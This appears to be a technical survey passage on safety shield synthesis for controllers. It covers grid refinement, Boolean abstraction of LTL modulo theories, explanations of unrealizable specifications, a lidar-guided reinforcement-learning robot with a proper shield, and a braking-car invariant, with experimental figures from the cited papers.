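Compression does not shorten synthesis. CAAP starts from the finished grid, after every simulation has run, so synthesis for the ball takes 271 seconds with compression and 218 without. The converter has less than a tenth as many cells as the ball but takes more than six times as long to synthesize, partly because its randomness requires 20 simulations from every sample point. Only a grid that has fewer cells from the start, such as the one in energy coordinates, avoids that simulation work.

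### Narrow cells only where they matter

If no good transformation is known, the grid can use cells of different sizes. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) used several grids at once in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*. Their method uses the coarsest grid wherever that succeeds and finer ones elsewhere, and computes transitions only for the parts it needs. In the related *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018), both the cell width and the time between decisions double from one grid to the next. Longer steps suit large cells because a plant that barely moves in one step may seem never to leave its cell.

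Another option is to keep the number of cells fixed and move the grid lines. *S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) does this by gradient descent on a smooth estimate of how far the runs of the abstraction can stray from the real ones. The transitions are conservative wherever the lines are, so the optimization can't make the abstraction unsound. The paper compares this method with two older ones, one that chooses the best common shape for all cells and one that splits cells whenever the abstraction produces a false counterexample.

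The experiment used a unicycle that has to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, and measured what share of the truly successful starting states each abstraction could verify. With 125,000 cells, moving the lines verified 24.9%, the common shape 22.0% and splitting 23.4%. With a million cells, the figures were 78.6%, 80.6% and 45.2%. For the first two methods, the number of cells mattered far more than their arrangement. The experiment assumed a known controller, so the lines had to suit only one motion from each state. A shield has to deal with every action the controller might propose, and different lines may suit different actions.

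Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, refine the grid during synthesis itself. Their method gives each state x a safety margin l(x), such as the distance to an obstacle, which is positive exactly when the state is safe. The value of a state is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if the controller does its best. For each cell C, the method computes a lower bound on this value by repeating

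V(C) = min( l(C), max over actions of the min over successor cells C′ of V(C′) )

where l(C) is a lower bound on the margin in the cell. This is the finite algorithm with numbers in place of yes and no. A similar calculation that assumes the best successor instead of the worst gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the upper bound is zero or less, the whole cell is lost, provided that the controller has finitely many actions and the calculation included all of them. The method halves each remaining cell along its longest side and computes the bounds again, until the undecided cells reach a minimum size.

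The cells with positive lower bounds can serve directly as a shield, which allows an action if all its successor cells also have positive bounds. Unlike the sampled ball shields, this one has a guarantee, although it needs only one simulation per cell and action. The method simulates from the centre of the cell and draws a box around the result, sized using a known limit on how fast nearby states of the plant can move apart. The plant has to be deterministic, and a strict guarantee also needs a bound on the simulation's numerical error.

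For a car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle, six rounds of refinement starting from 512,000 cells took 22 seconds on a laptop. Tabbara and colleagues tested larger systems on a harder task, reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. "Decided" is the share of the state space that the method could classify as winning or lost.

| System | Dimensions | Time | Decided |
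|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 4 min 52 s | 97.7% |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 21 min 41 s | 88.0% |
| Point with controlled acceleration | 4 | 31 min 50 s | 94.3% |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 1 min 4 s | 11.5% |

They also report that, at a similar cell size, their method certified more winning states for the car than the synthesis tool ROCS 2.0 and took under 3 seconds instead of 18. That run used a uniform grid, so refinement doesn't explain the advantage.

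The bicycle run failed despite its short time. The program ran out of its 18 gigabytes of memory in the ninth round, so the figures describe the state after eight. In five dimensions, the border between winning and lost states is a four-dimensional surface, so even a grid that is fine only near the border needs an enormous number of cells.

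## Numeric requirements in temporal logic

A grid needs many cells because the shield has to predict where the plant will go next. Some requirements need no grid, because they compare numbers in only a few fixed ways. For example, the requirement "the speed must be at most 2 whenever an obstacle is less than 5 metres away" applies equally at 1 metre and at 4, so it divides the infinitely many distances into two groups. If all the requirements are like this, a finite game can represent them exactly.

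### Temporal logic with numbers

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements over time. Its basic statements are true or false at each step, and operators such as "always", "next" and "until" relate the steps. For example, "always, if the robot turns left, then next it does not turn left" forbids two left turns in a row. In LTL modulo theories, the basic statements, called literals, may also compare numbers or other data. The theory fixes the kind of data and the operations and relations that literals can use, for example integers with addition and comparison.

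In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez and colleagues build shields from such specifications. Their main example has two integers. In each step the environment sets x, and then the controller proposes y, which the shield may replace. Two rules must always hold:

- If x is below 10, then y must be greater than 9 in the next step.
- If x is at least 10, then y must be at most x in the same step.

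Always answering y = 10 satisfies both rules, so the specification is realizable. A good shield should allow much more than that. The only fact about the past that matters is whether the previous x was below 10, because that triggers the first rule. The values that y may take are:

| Previous x | Current x below 10 | Current x at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10, or no previous step | any y | y ≤ x |
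| below 10 | y ≥ 10 | 10 ≤ y ≤ x |

Every entry contains at least one integer, so the controller can't get stuck. This table is the most permissive shield. It is easy to find by hand for two short rules, but for longer specifications the method has to compute automatically which values of x it can treat alike.

### Three classes of input

The first stage, Boolean abstraction, replaces each literal with a true-or-false variable. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) introduced it in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*. The example needs three variables, for x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The condition x ≥ 10 is the negation of the first literal, so it doesn't need its own variable.

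Besides replacing the literals, the abstraction adds a formula that describes which combinations of truth values the controller can produce. Without this formula, a synthesizer could treat the three variables as unrelated and satisfy both rules by making y > 9 and y ≤ x true at every step. But if x is 9, no integer y makes both true.

Once the environment has set x, the literal x < 10 is settled. The other two literals can form four truth patterns, and the value of x determines which of them the controller can produce:

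| Pattern | x ≤ 8 | x = 9 | x ≥ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > 9 and y ≤ x | impossible | impossible | y from 10 to x |
| y > 9 and y > x | y ≥ 10 | y ≥ 10 | y ≥ x + 1 |
| y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x | y ≤ x | y ≤ 9 | y ≤ 9 |
| y ≤ 9 and y > x | y from x + 1 to 9 | impossible | impossible |

The infinitely many values of x fall into three classes, and the controller can choose from the same patterns for every value in a class. The value 9 is the only member of its class because it leaves the controller only two patterns.

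In the Boolean game, the environment picks a class, and the controller picks one of the patterns that the class allows. The original rules, with variables in place of literals, determine which sequences of patterns are acceptable. Because every variable is Boolean, an ordinary LTL synthesizer can solve the game. Rodríguez and Sánchez proved that the Boolean specification is realizable exactly when the original one is.

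### Why the translation can be exact

To find the classes, the method considers sets of patterns and asks of each set whether some x leaves open exactly these patterns. For a set of two patterns, the question has this form:

Is there an x for which some y₁ produces the first pattern, some y₂ produces the second, and no y produces any other pattern?

The question has the form "there are ... such that for all ...", so it belongs to the exists-forall fragment of the theory. The method works if this fragment is decidable, as it is for linear arithmetic over the integers and polynomial arithmetic over the reals. Rodríguez and Sánchez proved that the realizability of LTL modulo theories is decidable for every theory that meets this condition.

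This is consistent with the undecidability results for hybrid automata, because each literal may compare only numbers from the same step. A specification can require the next y to be greater than 9, but not greater than the current x. Only the truth values of literals carry over from one step to the next, and these have finitely many combinations. The two-variable game cannot be expressed in the logic, because its next x is the sum of the current x and y. Temporal Stream Logic, a related language, lets a controller store a value and update it later. Rodríguez and Sánchez note that its realizability problem is undecidable even for safety requirements.

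The restriction also means the specification can't describe how the plant moves, so in the game x can jump from 5 to 5,000 in one step. If x is a measured distance and the requirement is that x never falls below 0, no shield exists, because the environment can choose −1. The user must instead state what the controller has to do in response to each measurement, for example "if the obstacle is less than 1 metre away, the speed must be 0". The shield then enforces that rule, but whether the rule prevents a collision depends on the plant's brakes, which the specification leaves out.

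### What it costs to find the classes

With n literals there are 2^n truth patterns and 2^(2^n) sets of patterns. The three literals in the example, including the one about x, give 8 patterns and 256 sets. Only three of those sets correspond to a class. Six literals give about 1.8 × 10^19 sets, far too many to try one by one.

Rodríguez and Sánchez shorten the search in two ways. If a set fails because a few of its conditions contradict each other, the search skips every other set that contains the same contradiction. If a set succeeds, the search skips all larger sets that include it, because an environment that tries to force a violation gains nothing by leaving the controller more options. The effect on an artificial series of specifications was large:

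| Literals | Trying every set | With the shorter search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 3.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 47 min | 17 s |
| 5 | no result | 69 s |
| 6 | no result | 6 min 42 s |

Seven literals took about an hour. The choice between integers and reals made little difference to these times.

The method can handle larger specifications if their literals fall into groups that share no variables with each other, because it can then process each group separately. One specification, based on an industrial train system, has 36 literals in eight groups. The largest group has 12 literals and took 1 hour and 50 minutes, and all eight took a little over three hours. The Boolean synthesizer then took 5 seconds to decide whether the specification was realizable. The number of literals that share variables therefore limits the method much more than the size of the numbers, which can be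 unbounded.

### From Boolean answers back to numbers

A Boolean controller can't run on its own, because the plant delivers and expects numbers. Two more components translate between them, so that each step works as follows:

1. The partitioner determines the class of x.
2. The Boolean controller chooses one of the patterns that this class leaves open.
3. The provider computes a number y that produces the chosen pattern.

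Suppose x was 5 in the previous step and is now 12. The partitioner finds the class x ≥ 10. The first rule requires y > 9 and the second requires y ≤ x, so the Boolean controller chooses the pattern in which both are true. The provider then returns an integer from 10 to 12.

In every step, each literal has the same truth value as the variable that replaced it. The original specification combines the literals in the same way that the Boolean specification combines the variables, so the two specifications also have the same truth value. Since the Boolean controller satisfies the Boolean specification, the numbers satisfy the original.

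The provider can call a solver at each step or use a Skolem function computed in advance. In their paper on functional synthesis, Rodríguez and colleagues prefer the function because a solver may not finish in time on a small embedded computer and may return different numbers for the same input. Their tool can also account for preferences. In the paper's example, 2 is always a safe answer, but they asked for the largest safe value, and the tool produced a function that returns the input x whenever x is at least 2.

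A function for such a preference exists only if the preference can be met for every input. If y must be greater than x, for instance, no function can also keep y below 100 for every x. A solver can drop the preference when it conflicts with the specification. For a shield, the most natural preference is for the safe number closest to the one the controller proposed. There is always a closest safe integer, but there may be no closest safe real number. If y must be greater than 9 and the controller proposes 5, for example, 9.1 is safe but 9.01 is closer, and any safe value can be improved on in the same way.

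### One controller or the whole winning region

Rodríguez and colleagues describe two ways to turn these components into a shield. The first computes a single Boolean controller and accepts a proposed y only if y produces the pattern the controller has chosen. The second computes the winning region of the Boolean game and accepts y if the winning region permits its pattern.

Suppose the single controller in the example always chooses a pattern with y > 9. With a sequence of inputs and proposals from the paper, and replacements as close as possible to the proposals, the two shields behave as follows:

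| Step | x | Proposed y | Shield from the winning region | Shield from one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | accepts 6 | replaces it with 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | accepts 5 | replaces it with 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | accepts 13 | accepts 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | accepts 16 | accepts 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | replaces it with 10 | replaces it with 10 |

Only the last proposal breaks a rule. The previous x was 5, so y must be at least 10, and the current x is 10, so y must be at most 10. The shield from one controller also overrides two harmless proposals.

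The first design leaves some freedom within each pattern because the outputs are numbers. At x = 1,000, for example, this shield accepts anything from 10 to 1,000. If all outputs were true or false, the design would be pointless, because the shield would determine every output. The single controller is faster to compute than the winning region, and any LTL synthesizer can produce it.

The abstraction can also save computing time by making the shield less permissive. The shorter search can leave out the class x ≤ 8 without changing whether a shield exists, because this class allows both patterns available at x = 9 and one more. But the shield then treats every x below 10 as if it were 9 and has no entry for the pattern "y ≤ 9 and y > x".

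Suppose x is 0, the previous x was 20, and the controller proposes y = 2. Neither rule restricts y in this step, so a shield with all three classes accepts 2. A shield with only the minimal classes replaces it with 0, the closest number it can use. For any x up to 8, this shield unnecessarily rejects all numbers from x + 1 to 9.

The most permissive shield therefore needs both the complete set of classes and the winning region, and takes the most computation. The most restrictive one uses the minimal classes and a single controller. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a restrictive shield may be preferable for especially critical tasks, where the specification should take priority over the controller. This is doubtful because both shields satisfy the specification. The restrictive one is safer only if the specification is incomplete and the extra restrictions happen to cover what is missing.

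### An earlier shield for real-valued signals

*Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already dealt with impossible patterns. In one example, the relative error μ of a car engine's air-fuel ratio must satisfy |μ| < 0.2 in power mode and |μ| < 0.02 after the engine returns to normal mode. A Boolean shield that treats these two conditions as unrelated may output truth values that require |μ| to be below 0.02 but not below 0.2, which no number can satisfy.

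Their method uses a linear constraint solver to find such combinations during synthesis. The safety game then forbids the shield from outputting an impossible combination and ignores inputs that can never occur. They tested it on 13 specifications from seven applications, including cruise control, groups of drones and blood glucose control. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds.

When this shield has to correct a value, it first extrapolates from recent values of the signal and checks whether the result fits the required pattern. If not, it calls the solver with a preference for values close to the recent average. Without that preference, the solver could return any number between −0.2 and 0.2 in power mode, and a signal that jumps around in this range may be useless in practice.

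In the engine experiment, the shield corrected the error signal that other components read, but it didn't change the mixture in the engine. Wu and colleagues say their aim is to protect the rest of the system from a faulty output, not to repair the faulty part. The guarantee therefore covers the shield's output values. It extends to the physical system only if those values are commands that the plant carries out.

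The method handles conditions that involve both inputs and outputs poorly. Wu and colleagues consider such conditions rare, and accept a pattern containing them only if a suitable output exists for every input. In the integer example, "y > 9 and y ≤ x" fails this test because no y satisfies it when x is 0. But the shield needs this pattern whenever x is below 10 at one step and at least 10 at the next. Boolean abstraction avoids the problem by recording which patterns are possible separately for each class of inputs.

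Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with the older ones on the same 13 specifications. Their shields took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output, compared with 0.557 for the older ones, and the Boolean step took less than half as long. Choosing the safe output closest to the proposal raised the new shields' average to only 0.171 milliseconds.

The comparison is rough, because the older method's times closely match figures from the 2019 paper and so probably come from a different computer. They also appear to include both extrapolation and solver time. When extrapolation succeeds, the older shield doesn't need the solver, and extrapolation alone takes 0.27 milliseconds on average. Both methods are fast enough for a controller that acts every few milliseconds. More importantly, the newer method also handles integers, polynomial constraints and any other theory that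 meets the exists-forall condition.

### When no shield exists

A small change to the rules can make a specification unrealizable. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, by Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), starts from this pair:

- If x is below 2, then y must be greater than 1 in the next step.
- If x is at least 2, then y must be less than x in the same step.

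Over the integers, the environment wins by setting x to 1 and then to 2. In the second step, y has to be greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible. Over the reals, a controller that always sets y to 1.5 satisfies both rules. The user therefore has to choose the theory that matches the hardware. If an actuator accepts only whole-number settings, a shield computed over the reals may output a value the actuator can't accept.

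The sequence "1, then 2" is an unconditional explanation, a fixed list of inputs that leads to a violation whatever the controller does. It is much easier to understand than a complete strategy for the environment, which can be a large automaton even for a short specification. It also suggests repairing the specification by letting y equal x in the second rule.

To find such a list, the method copies the variables for each of k steps and checks whether some inputs make a rule fail within these steps, whatever the outputs are. It starts at k = 1 and increases k by one each time, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. Requirements that reach beyond the last step count as satisfied. In the example, one step isn't enough, because the first rule concerns only the next step and y can always be less than x. With two steps, the solver finds 1 and 2. The user can also ask for inputs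 that change as little as possible from step to step, to see whether the specification fails even without sudden jumps.

Some unrealizable specifications have no unconditional explanation, because the environment has to react to what the controller does. A conditional explanation gives each input as a function of the earlier outputs. The paper illustrates this with four rules for integers:

- If x is below 5, then y must be greater than 9 three steps later.
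- If x is from 5 to 9, then the next y must be greater than 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
- If x is from 10 to 15, then y must be less than x.
- If x is above 15, then y must be greater than x.

The environment can win in two steps by starting with x = 7. If the controller answers with a negative y, the next y must be greater than 9, so the environment sets x to 10, which requires y to be less than 10. If the first y is 0 or more, the next y must be at most 9, so the environment sets x to 18, which requires y to be greater than 18. The environment has to choose its second x after seeing the first y, because no single value wins in both cases.

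There is also an unconditional explanation, but it takes four steps. The environment sets x to a value below 5 and, three steps later, to 10. Then y must be greater than 9 and less than 10. Whether a short conditional explanation is better than a longer unconditional one depends on the user, and the two may reveal different faults.

Rodríguez and colleagues show this with a simulated drone that has to avoid obstacles in the wind. The unconditional explanation is a fixed sequence of gusts that pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the specification allows wind that is too strong. This fits the simulator, where the wind can move the drone by up to 0.6 units per step in each direction and the drone can counteract only 0.5. In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, then a stronger one pushes it the opposite way. That suggests repairing the specification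 differently, by limiting how quickly the wind can change direction.

The search can work on the arithmetic formulas directly, or it can start from the Boolean abstraction, use a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, and then replace each class in the answer with a number from that class. Rodríguez and colleagues tested both methods on 16 specifications, grouped in pairs where one had an explanation of the given length and the other did not. They searched up to 100 steps because a specification with deadlines of 0.2 seconds and 20 seconds already needs that many.

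| Explanation | Maximum steps | Using the Boolean abstraction | Using arithmetic directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 10 | 0.01–0.03 s | 0.26–0.44 s |
| Unconditional | 50 | 0.36–0.61 s | 0.52–0.88 s |
| Unconditional | 100 | 8–14 s | 11–19 s |
| Conditional | 10 | 16 of 16 finished, in 341–5,343 s | 11 of 16 finished, in 493–7,837 s |
| Conditional | 20 | 8 of 16 finished, in 475–6,563 s | 3 of 16 finished, in 681–7,029 s |

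Searching for unconditional explanations takes little computation, but failing to find one is inconclusive. The conditional search succeeds at some length for every unrealizable safety specification, though the table shows that this length may be too large to search in practice. The paper mentions a compromise in which the environment observes the controller's outputs at only a few chosen moments, but doesn't test it.

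The times in the third column exclude the abstraction step. The paper lists 3 to 7 seconds for it, but for six of the eight original specifications that figure is identical to the time Rodríguez and Sánchez reported for the later realizability check. Their abstraction of the train specification took over three hours, while the direct search for an unconditional explanation of up to 100 steps took 17 seconds. The direct search is therefore the better first attempt for a user who does not yet have an abstraction. A user who has tried and failed to build a shield already has one and can reuse it.

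## A lidar-guided robot: guaranteeing that a safe action always exists

A shield built from an unrealizable specification can reach a situation where every action breaks a rule. It then has nothing to output, and no default action is certain to be safe on a moving machine. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this for robots whose sensor readings and actions are real numbers. They call a shield proper if it has a safe action in every situation. They check this before the robot moves, using Boolean abstraction to turn the numeric rules into a finite game.

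### The proper shield

Let φ(a, o, h) be true if action a satisfies all the rules, given the current observation o and the shield's memory h. The memory holds whatever the rules need to know about the past, which may be nothing. A proper shield is a function ζ that turns a proposed action into a final one so that

φ(ζ(a, o, h), o, h) is true for every a, o and h

The check treats o and h as the environment's choices and a as the controller's. If it fails, the user has to relax the rules or change the robot.

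The check covers every o and h, including combinations that a shielded robot would never reach. It can therefore reject a shield that would have worked, as Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the appendix to a longer version of the paper.

Their simplest example is a point on a line. Its position x is above 0 and at most 1, its action a lies between −1 and 1, and its next position is x + a. To keep the point from going below 0, they use this rule:

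always, if 0 < x ≤ 1, then a must not be less than −x

At x = 0.3, the shield accepts a = −0.2 and rejects a = −0.5. The rule predicts the next position using only the current x and a, so it compares only numbers from the same step, as LTL modulo theories requires.

Read literally, the rule has a gap. At x = 0.3 it allows a = −0.3, which takes the point to exactly 0. The rule's condition requires x to be above 0, so the rule no longer applies there, and the point may then move to −0.5. Changing the condition to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 closes the gap. The realizability check can't find this kind of mistake, because it only detects rules that are too strict.

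### Choosing the nearest safe action

There are too many real-valued actions to try one by one, but the shield can measure the distance between them and look for the safe action closest to the proposed one. In the example, when x = 0.3 and the proposed action is −0.5, the closest safe action is −0.3. An action of 0.9 would also satisfy the rule, but it would move the point in the opposite direction.

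At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. It fills in the rules with the current observation and memory.
2. If the proposed action satisfies them, the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise, an optimizer looks for the closest safe action, within a time limit.
4. If the optimizer finds nothing in time, a constraint solver supplies any safe action.

Choosing the closest action as the replacement guarantees nothing about long-run performance. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, where they choose replacements in the same way. They describe choosing the best replacement as an open problem.

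### Rules from lidar distances

In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a target in a rectangular room without a map. The start, the target and the rectangular obstacles change from episode to episode, but the obstacles don't move within an episode. The robot knows its position and heading and the target's position. It senses obstacles only with a lidar, which measures distances along 23 laser beams spread around the robot. In each step, the robot first turns by a₁ (right if positive) and then moves by a₀ (forward if positive).

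A turn can swing a corner of the robot into an obstacle. For each beam i, Kim and colleagues calculated in advance a threshold Tᵢ from the area that the robot sweeps when it turns right as far as it can in one step. The rule for right turns is:

if any distance lᵢ is at most Tᵢ, then a₁ ≤ 0

The rule for left turns mirrors it. Both are cautious, because a nearby obstacle rules out even a slight turn in that direction.

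The rule for forward motion has to account for the turn that comes first. Let θᵢ be the angle of beam i, measured clockwise from the robot's left, so that straight ahead is 90 degrees. After the turn, the same obstacle lies at the angle θᵢ − a₁. With W for the robot's width and H for the distance from the lidar to the robot's front, every forward beam must satisfy:

if lᵢ·|cos(θᵢ − a₁)| ≤ W/2, then a₀ + H < lᵢ·|sin(θᵢ − a₁)|

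The first part tests whether the obstacle is in the robot's path, and the second keeps the front of the robot short of it. Suppose the robot is 40 centimetres wide, its front is 20 centimetres ahead of the lidar, and a beam 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead measures 50 centimetres. If the robot drives straight on, the obstacle is 25 centimetres to the side, which is more than half the robot's width (20 centimetres), so this beam does not limit how far it can move. If the robot first turns right by 30 degrees, the obstacle is directly in front of it, and the robot must move less than 30 centimetres.

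Kim and colleagues work with polynomial arithmetic over the reals, which has no sines or cosines. A standard workaround is to have the controller choose two numbers c and s, with c² + s² = 1, instead of the turning angle a₁. The cosine and sine of θᵢ − a₁ are then linear in c and s.

Standing still satisfies all these rules unless an obstacle is already touching the robot, so the collision rules alone are easy to realize. But they let the robot stay where it is forever. In the experiments, many runs that would have ended in a collision instead ended with the robot moving back and forth until time ran out.

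### Rules about the past

To break such loops, a rule has to refer to earlier steps. Kim and colleagues explain the difficulty with the point on the line. They divide the line into finitely many regions and require that a point that is in a region must not be there in any of the next i steps. To check this requirement, the specification has to describe how the point moves, and the natural way to write that is

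x = ◁x + ◁a

Here ◁ is the look-back operator, and ◁x is the value that x had one step earlier.

This operator makes realizability undecidable in general. Kim and colleagues give "always y > ◁x" as a form of requirement for which synthesis is already undecidable. The operator passes exact numbers from one step to the next, so a value can affect steps arbitrarily far in the future. A specification could require y = ◁y + 1 in one situation and y = ◁y − 1 in another, and two such variables can serve as the counters of a two-counter machine.

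The requirement about regions doesn't need the exact position, only the region. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the equation with one statement for each region r:

always, if x + a is in r, then in the next step x is in r

Both numbers in the first part come from the current step, and only a yes-or-no fact passes to the next one. For example, suppose the regions are 0.1 wide, x is 0.32 and a is 0.25. The equation gives a next position of 0.57. The new statement is only that the next position is between 0.5 and 0.6, which is all the requirement uses.

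Kim and colleagues call the specifications that allow this rewriting the anticipation fragment. In this fragment, the current observation and action must fully determine the next values that matter, and each condition may compare such a value only with constants. Other inputs, such as a wind reading, can remain unpredictable. The first version of the paper uses the same construction for a robot in the plane, where the statement tests whether the point (x + d·cos θ, y + d·sin θ) lies in a region.

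They conclude that realizability is decidable throughout the fragment. Strictly, this holds for the rewritten specification, which can be harder to satisfy than the original. Suppose the regions are 1 wide, a step is at most 0.4, and the point must leave its region at every step. If it starts at 0.8, it can alternate between 0.8 and 1.2 forever. Under the rewritten specification, the environment may place it anywhere between 1 and 2 after the first step. From 1.5, no allowed step leaves the region, so the check fails.

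No rewriting could avoid this for the whole fragment, because a position that changes by exactly 1 in each step is itself a counter. The error does not compromise safety, however, because a controller that handles the environment's additional freedom also handles the exact motion.

The shield keeps a queue of the robot's recent steps. Each entry records the robot's position, heading and action, rounded to grid cells. The shield rejects an action if the queue already contains the same action cell for the same cell of position and heading. In the first version, Kim and colleagues called this a liveness requirement, which requires that something good eventually happens. But it is a safety property, because a repetition can be detected as soon as it occurs, and it doesn't guarantee that the robot ever arrives.

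### No failures in 500 episodes

The loop rule makes the realizability check necessary. Kim and colleagues tested nine versions of the shield for 500 episodes each without running the check first, and counted the episodes in which the shield found no action that satisfied all the rules.

| Remembered steps | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
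| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer memory forbids more actions, and coarser cells make each remembered action forbid more. With 100 remembered steps and 30 cells, the shield never ran out of safe actions, but the offline check proved this specification unrealizable. A likely explanation is that 100 remembered actions can cover all 30 cells, while 13 can't. A robot would have to stay in one place for a long time to try them all, and this may never happen in random episodes.

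By the calculation used for the bouncing ball, 500 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.1%, so testing couldn't have settled the question. The check is also limited, because it shows that some combination of observation and memory leaves no safe action but doesn't show that a shielded robot can reach that combination.

Kim and colleagues say they ran the remaining experiments with a configuration that had passed the check, which they give as 30 remembered steps and 13 cells. None of the nine versions has these values. They probably swapped the two numbers and meant 13 remembered steps and 30 cells.

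Even this configuration can't be safe for every possible lidar reading. A robot with room for only tiny movements would use up its few safe action cells within 13 steps. The check takes the range of inputs that the user declares, and its result presumably depends on that range.

Since standing still satisfies the collision rules, nearly all the failures in the table must come from adding the loop rule. A designer could avoid them by dropping that rule whenever it conflicts with the others. Kim and colleagues treat both kinds of rule as equally binding, so a rule meant to save time can leave the robot without a safe action.

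According to the first version of the paper, writing rules that were both reasonable and realizable was a major bottleneck. Rodríguez and colleagues, who address this problem by explaining why specifications are unrealizable, write that shields are usually unrealizable.

### Five agents in the room

Kim and colleagues added the shield to five agents after training. Two were fully trained, and two came from an earlier stage of training. The fifth was the first trained agent without its lidar input, so it steered towards the target without sensing obstacles, though the shield still had the lidar. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target and, after the slash, the percentage that ended in a collision, averaged over five sets of 100 runs.

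| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | With loop rule | With optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Trained B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Partly trained A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Partly trained B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| No lidar input | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

For the trained agents, the collision rules eliminated collisions without raising the success rate. Runs that would have ended in a collision mostly timed out instead. The same happened on a larger scale to the agent without lidar input. Its collision rate fell from 78% to 0, but 60% of its runs ended without reaching the target.

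Kim and colleagues describe the optimizer's effect as small, which is true for the first four agents. But for the agent without lidar input, the optimizer raised the success rate from 47% to 69%, a larger gain than the loop rule or the collision rules had produced. This agent needs correction often, and it has access to the direction of the target. In this experiment the optimizer minimized only the change in the robot's turn, so a corrected action stayed as close to that direction as the rules allowed.

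The remaining 1% of collisions came from gaps between the lidar beams. Neighbouring beams are about 15 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of roughly 26 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre, so the corner of an obstacle can go undetected. Kim and colleagues note that more beams would prevent these collisions. The shield guarantees that the robot avoids every point a beam has hit, which is weaker than avoiding every obstacle. The agent had no collisions under the collision rules alone, perhaps because it spent more time stuck in places it had already sensed.

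The paper's appendix compares the shield with a method that penalizes collisions during training and adjusts the penalty automatically. That method's five best agents from 50 training runs reached the target in 85 to 88% of cases and collided in 5 to 9%. Agents from ordinary training collided in 3%, so by these figures the method was no improvement, though Kim and colleagues call it a marginal one. The shield can be combined with either kind of training.

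### Four agents that must keep apart

The second experiment uses a simulation called Particle World, in which four agents must cross to the opposite side of a map while keeping a minimum distance from one another. The agents were trained without this distance requirement, and a single violation ends the episode as a failure.

| Model | Success without shield | Collisions without shield | Success with shield | Collisions with shield |
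|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| B | 53% | 47% | 95% | 0% |
| C | 64% | 36% | 96% | 0% |
| D | 66% | 34% | 97% | 0% |

Without a shield, every failure was a collision. The shield turned most of these failures into successes, unlike in the room, where it often left the robot stuck. Kim and colleagues say the shielded agents never collided because the positions of all the agents are visible, so the rules can cover every way two agents might come too close. The absence of walls and corners that could trap an agent may explain the higher success rate.

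### One step ahead

A proper shield guarantees that a safe action exists, but not that it will find one in time. The optimizer has a time limit, but the solver that takes over from it doesn't. In a comparison of shielding methods, Kim and colleagues say their own method doesn't meet the requirement of real-time operation, and they call the time needed to compute a safe replacement an open problem. Simple if-then rules are fast enough, but when they reject an action they can only fall back on a fixed default. For this robot, standing still would be a reasonable default while the solver works, since at worst it breaks the loop rule.

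The rules also depend on the robot's ability to stop. They cover only the next step, which is enough if the robot can stand still in that step and the obstacles don't move, but not if the plant has momentum. Suppose a vehicle is 10 metres from a wall, moves 4 metres per step, and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step at each step. A rule that forbids only reaching the wall in the next step allows the vehicle to keep its speed for two steps, which leaves it 2 metres from the wall. Even with full braking, it then moves another 3 metres and hits the wall. If it had braked from the start, it would have stopped after 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres.

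The realizability check would reject this rule, because no action satisfies it when the robot is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per step. The check wouldn't produce a better rule, though. The algorithm for finite games computes the winning region, but here the user has to supply it, in this case as a rule based on braking distance.

Corsi and colleagues run the full computation on a grid for a robot in unknown surroundings, so their shields cover an unlimited number of future steps. They treat everything the robot can't yet see as unsafe, which ensures it always has a safe action within the area it can see. Preparing such a shield took a few minutes, and updating it at each step took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

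## Nonlinear plants: shields from invariants

A braking-distance rule works because it describes a set of states that the vehicle never has to leave. One such set and a controller that keeps the system inside it are enough for a shield. The approach doesn't require a grid or the whole winning region, so it can handle plants with many more variables.

### A braking car

A car is d metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. Consider the states with 10d − v² ≥ 0. Under full braking, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −5, so 10d − v² changes at the rate

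10·(−v) − 2v·(−5) = 0

The quantity stays the same until the car stops, so a car that brakes fully never leaves the set. The set also excludes every state beyond the wall, because v² can't be negative. The set is therefore an inductive invariant for a car that starts inside it and brakes fully. At 10 metres per second the car needs 10 metres to stop, and at 20 it needs 40.

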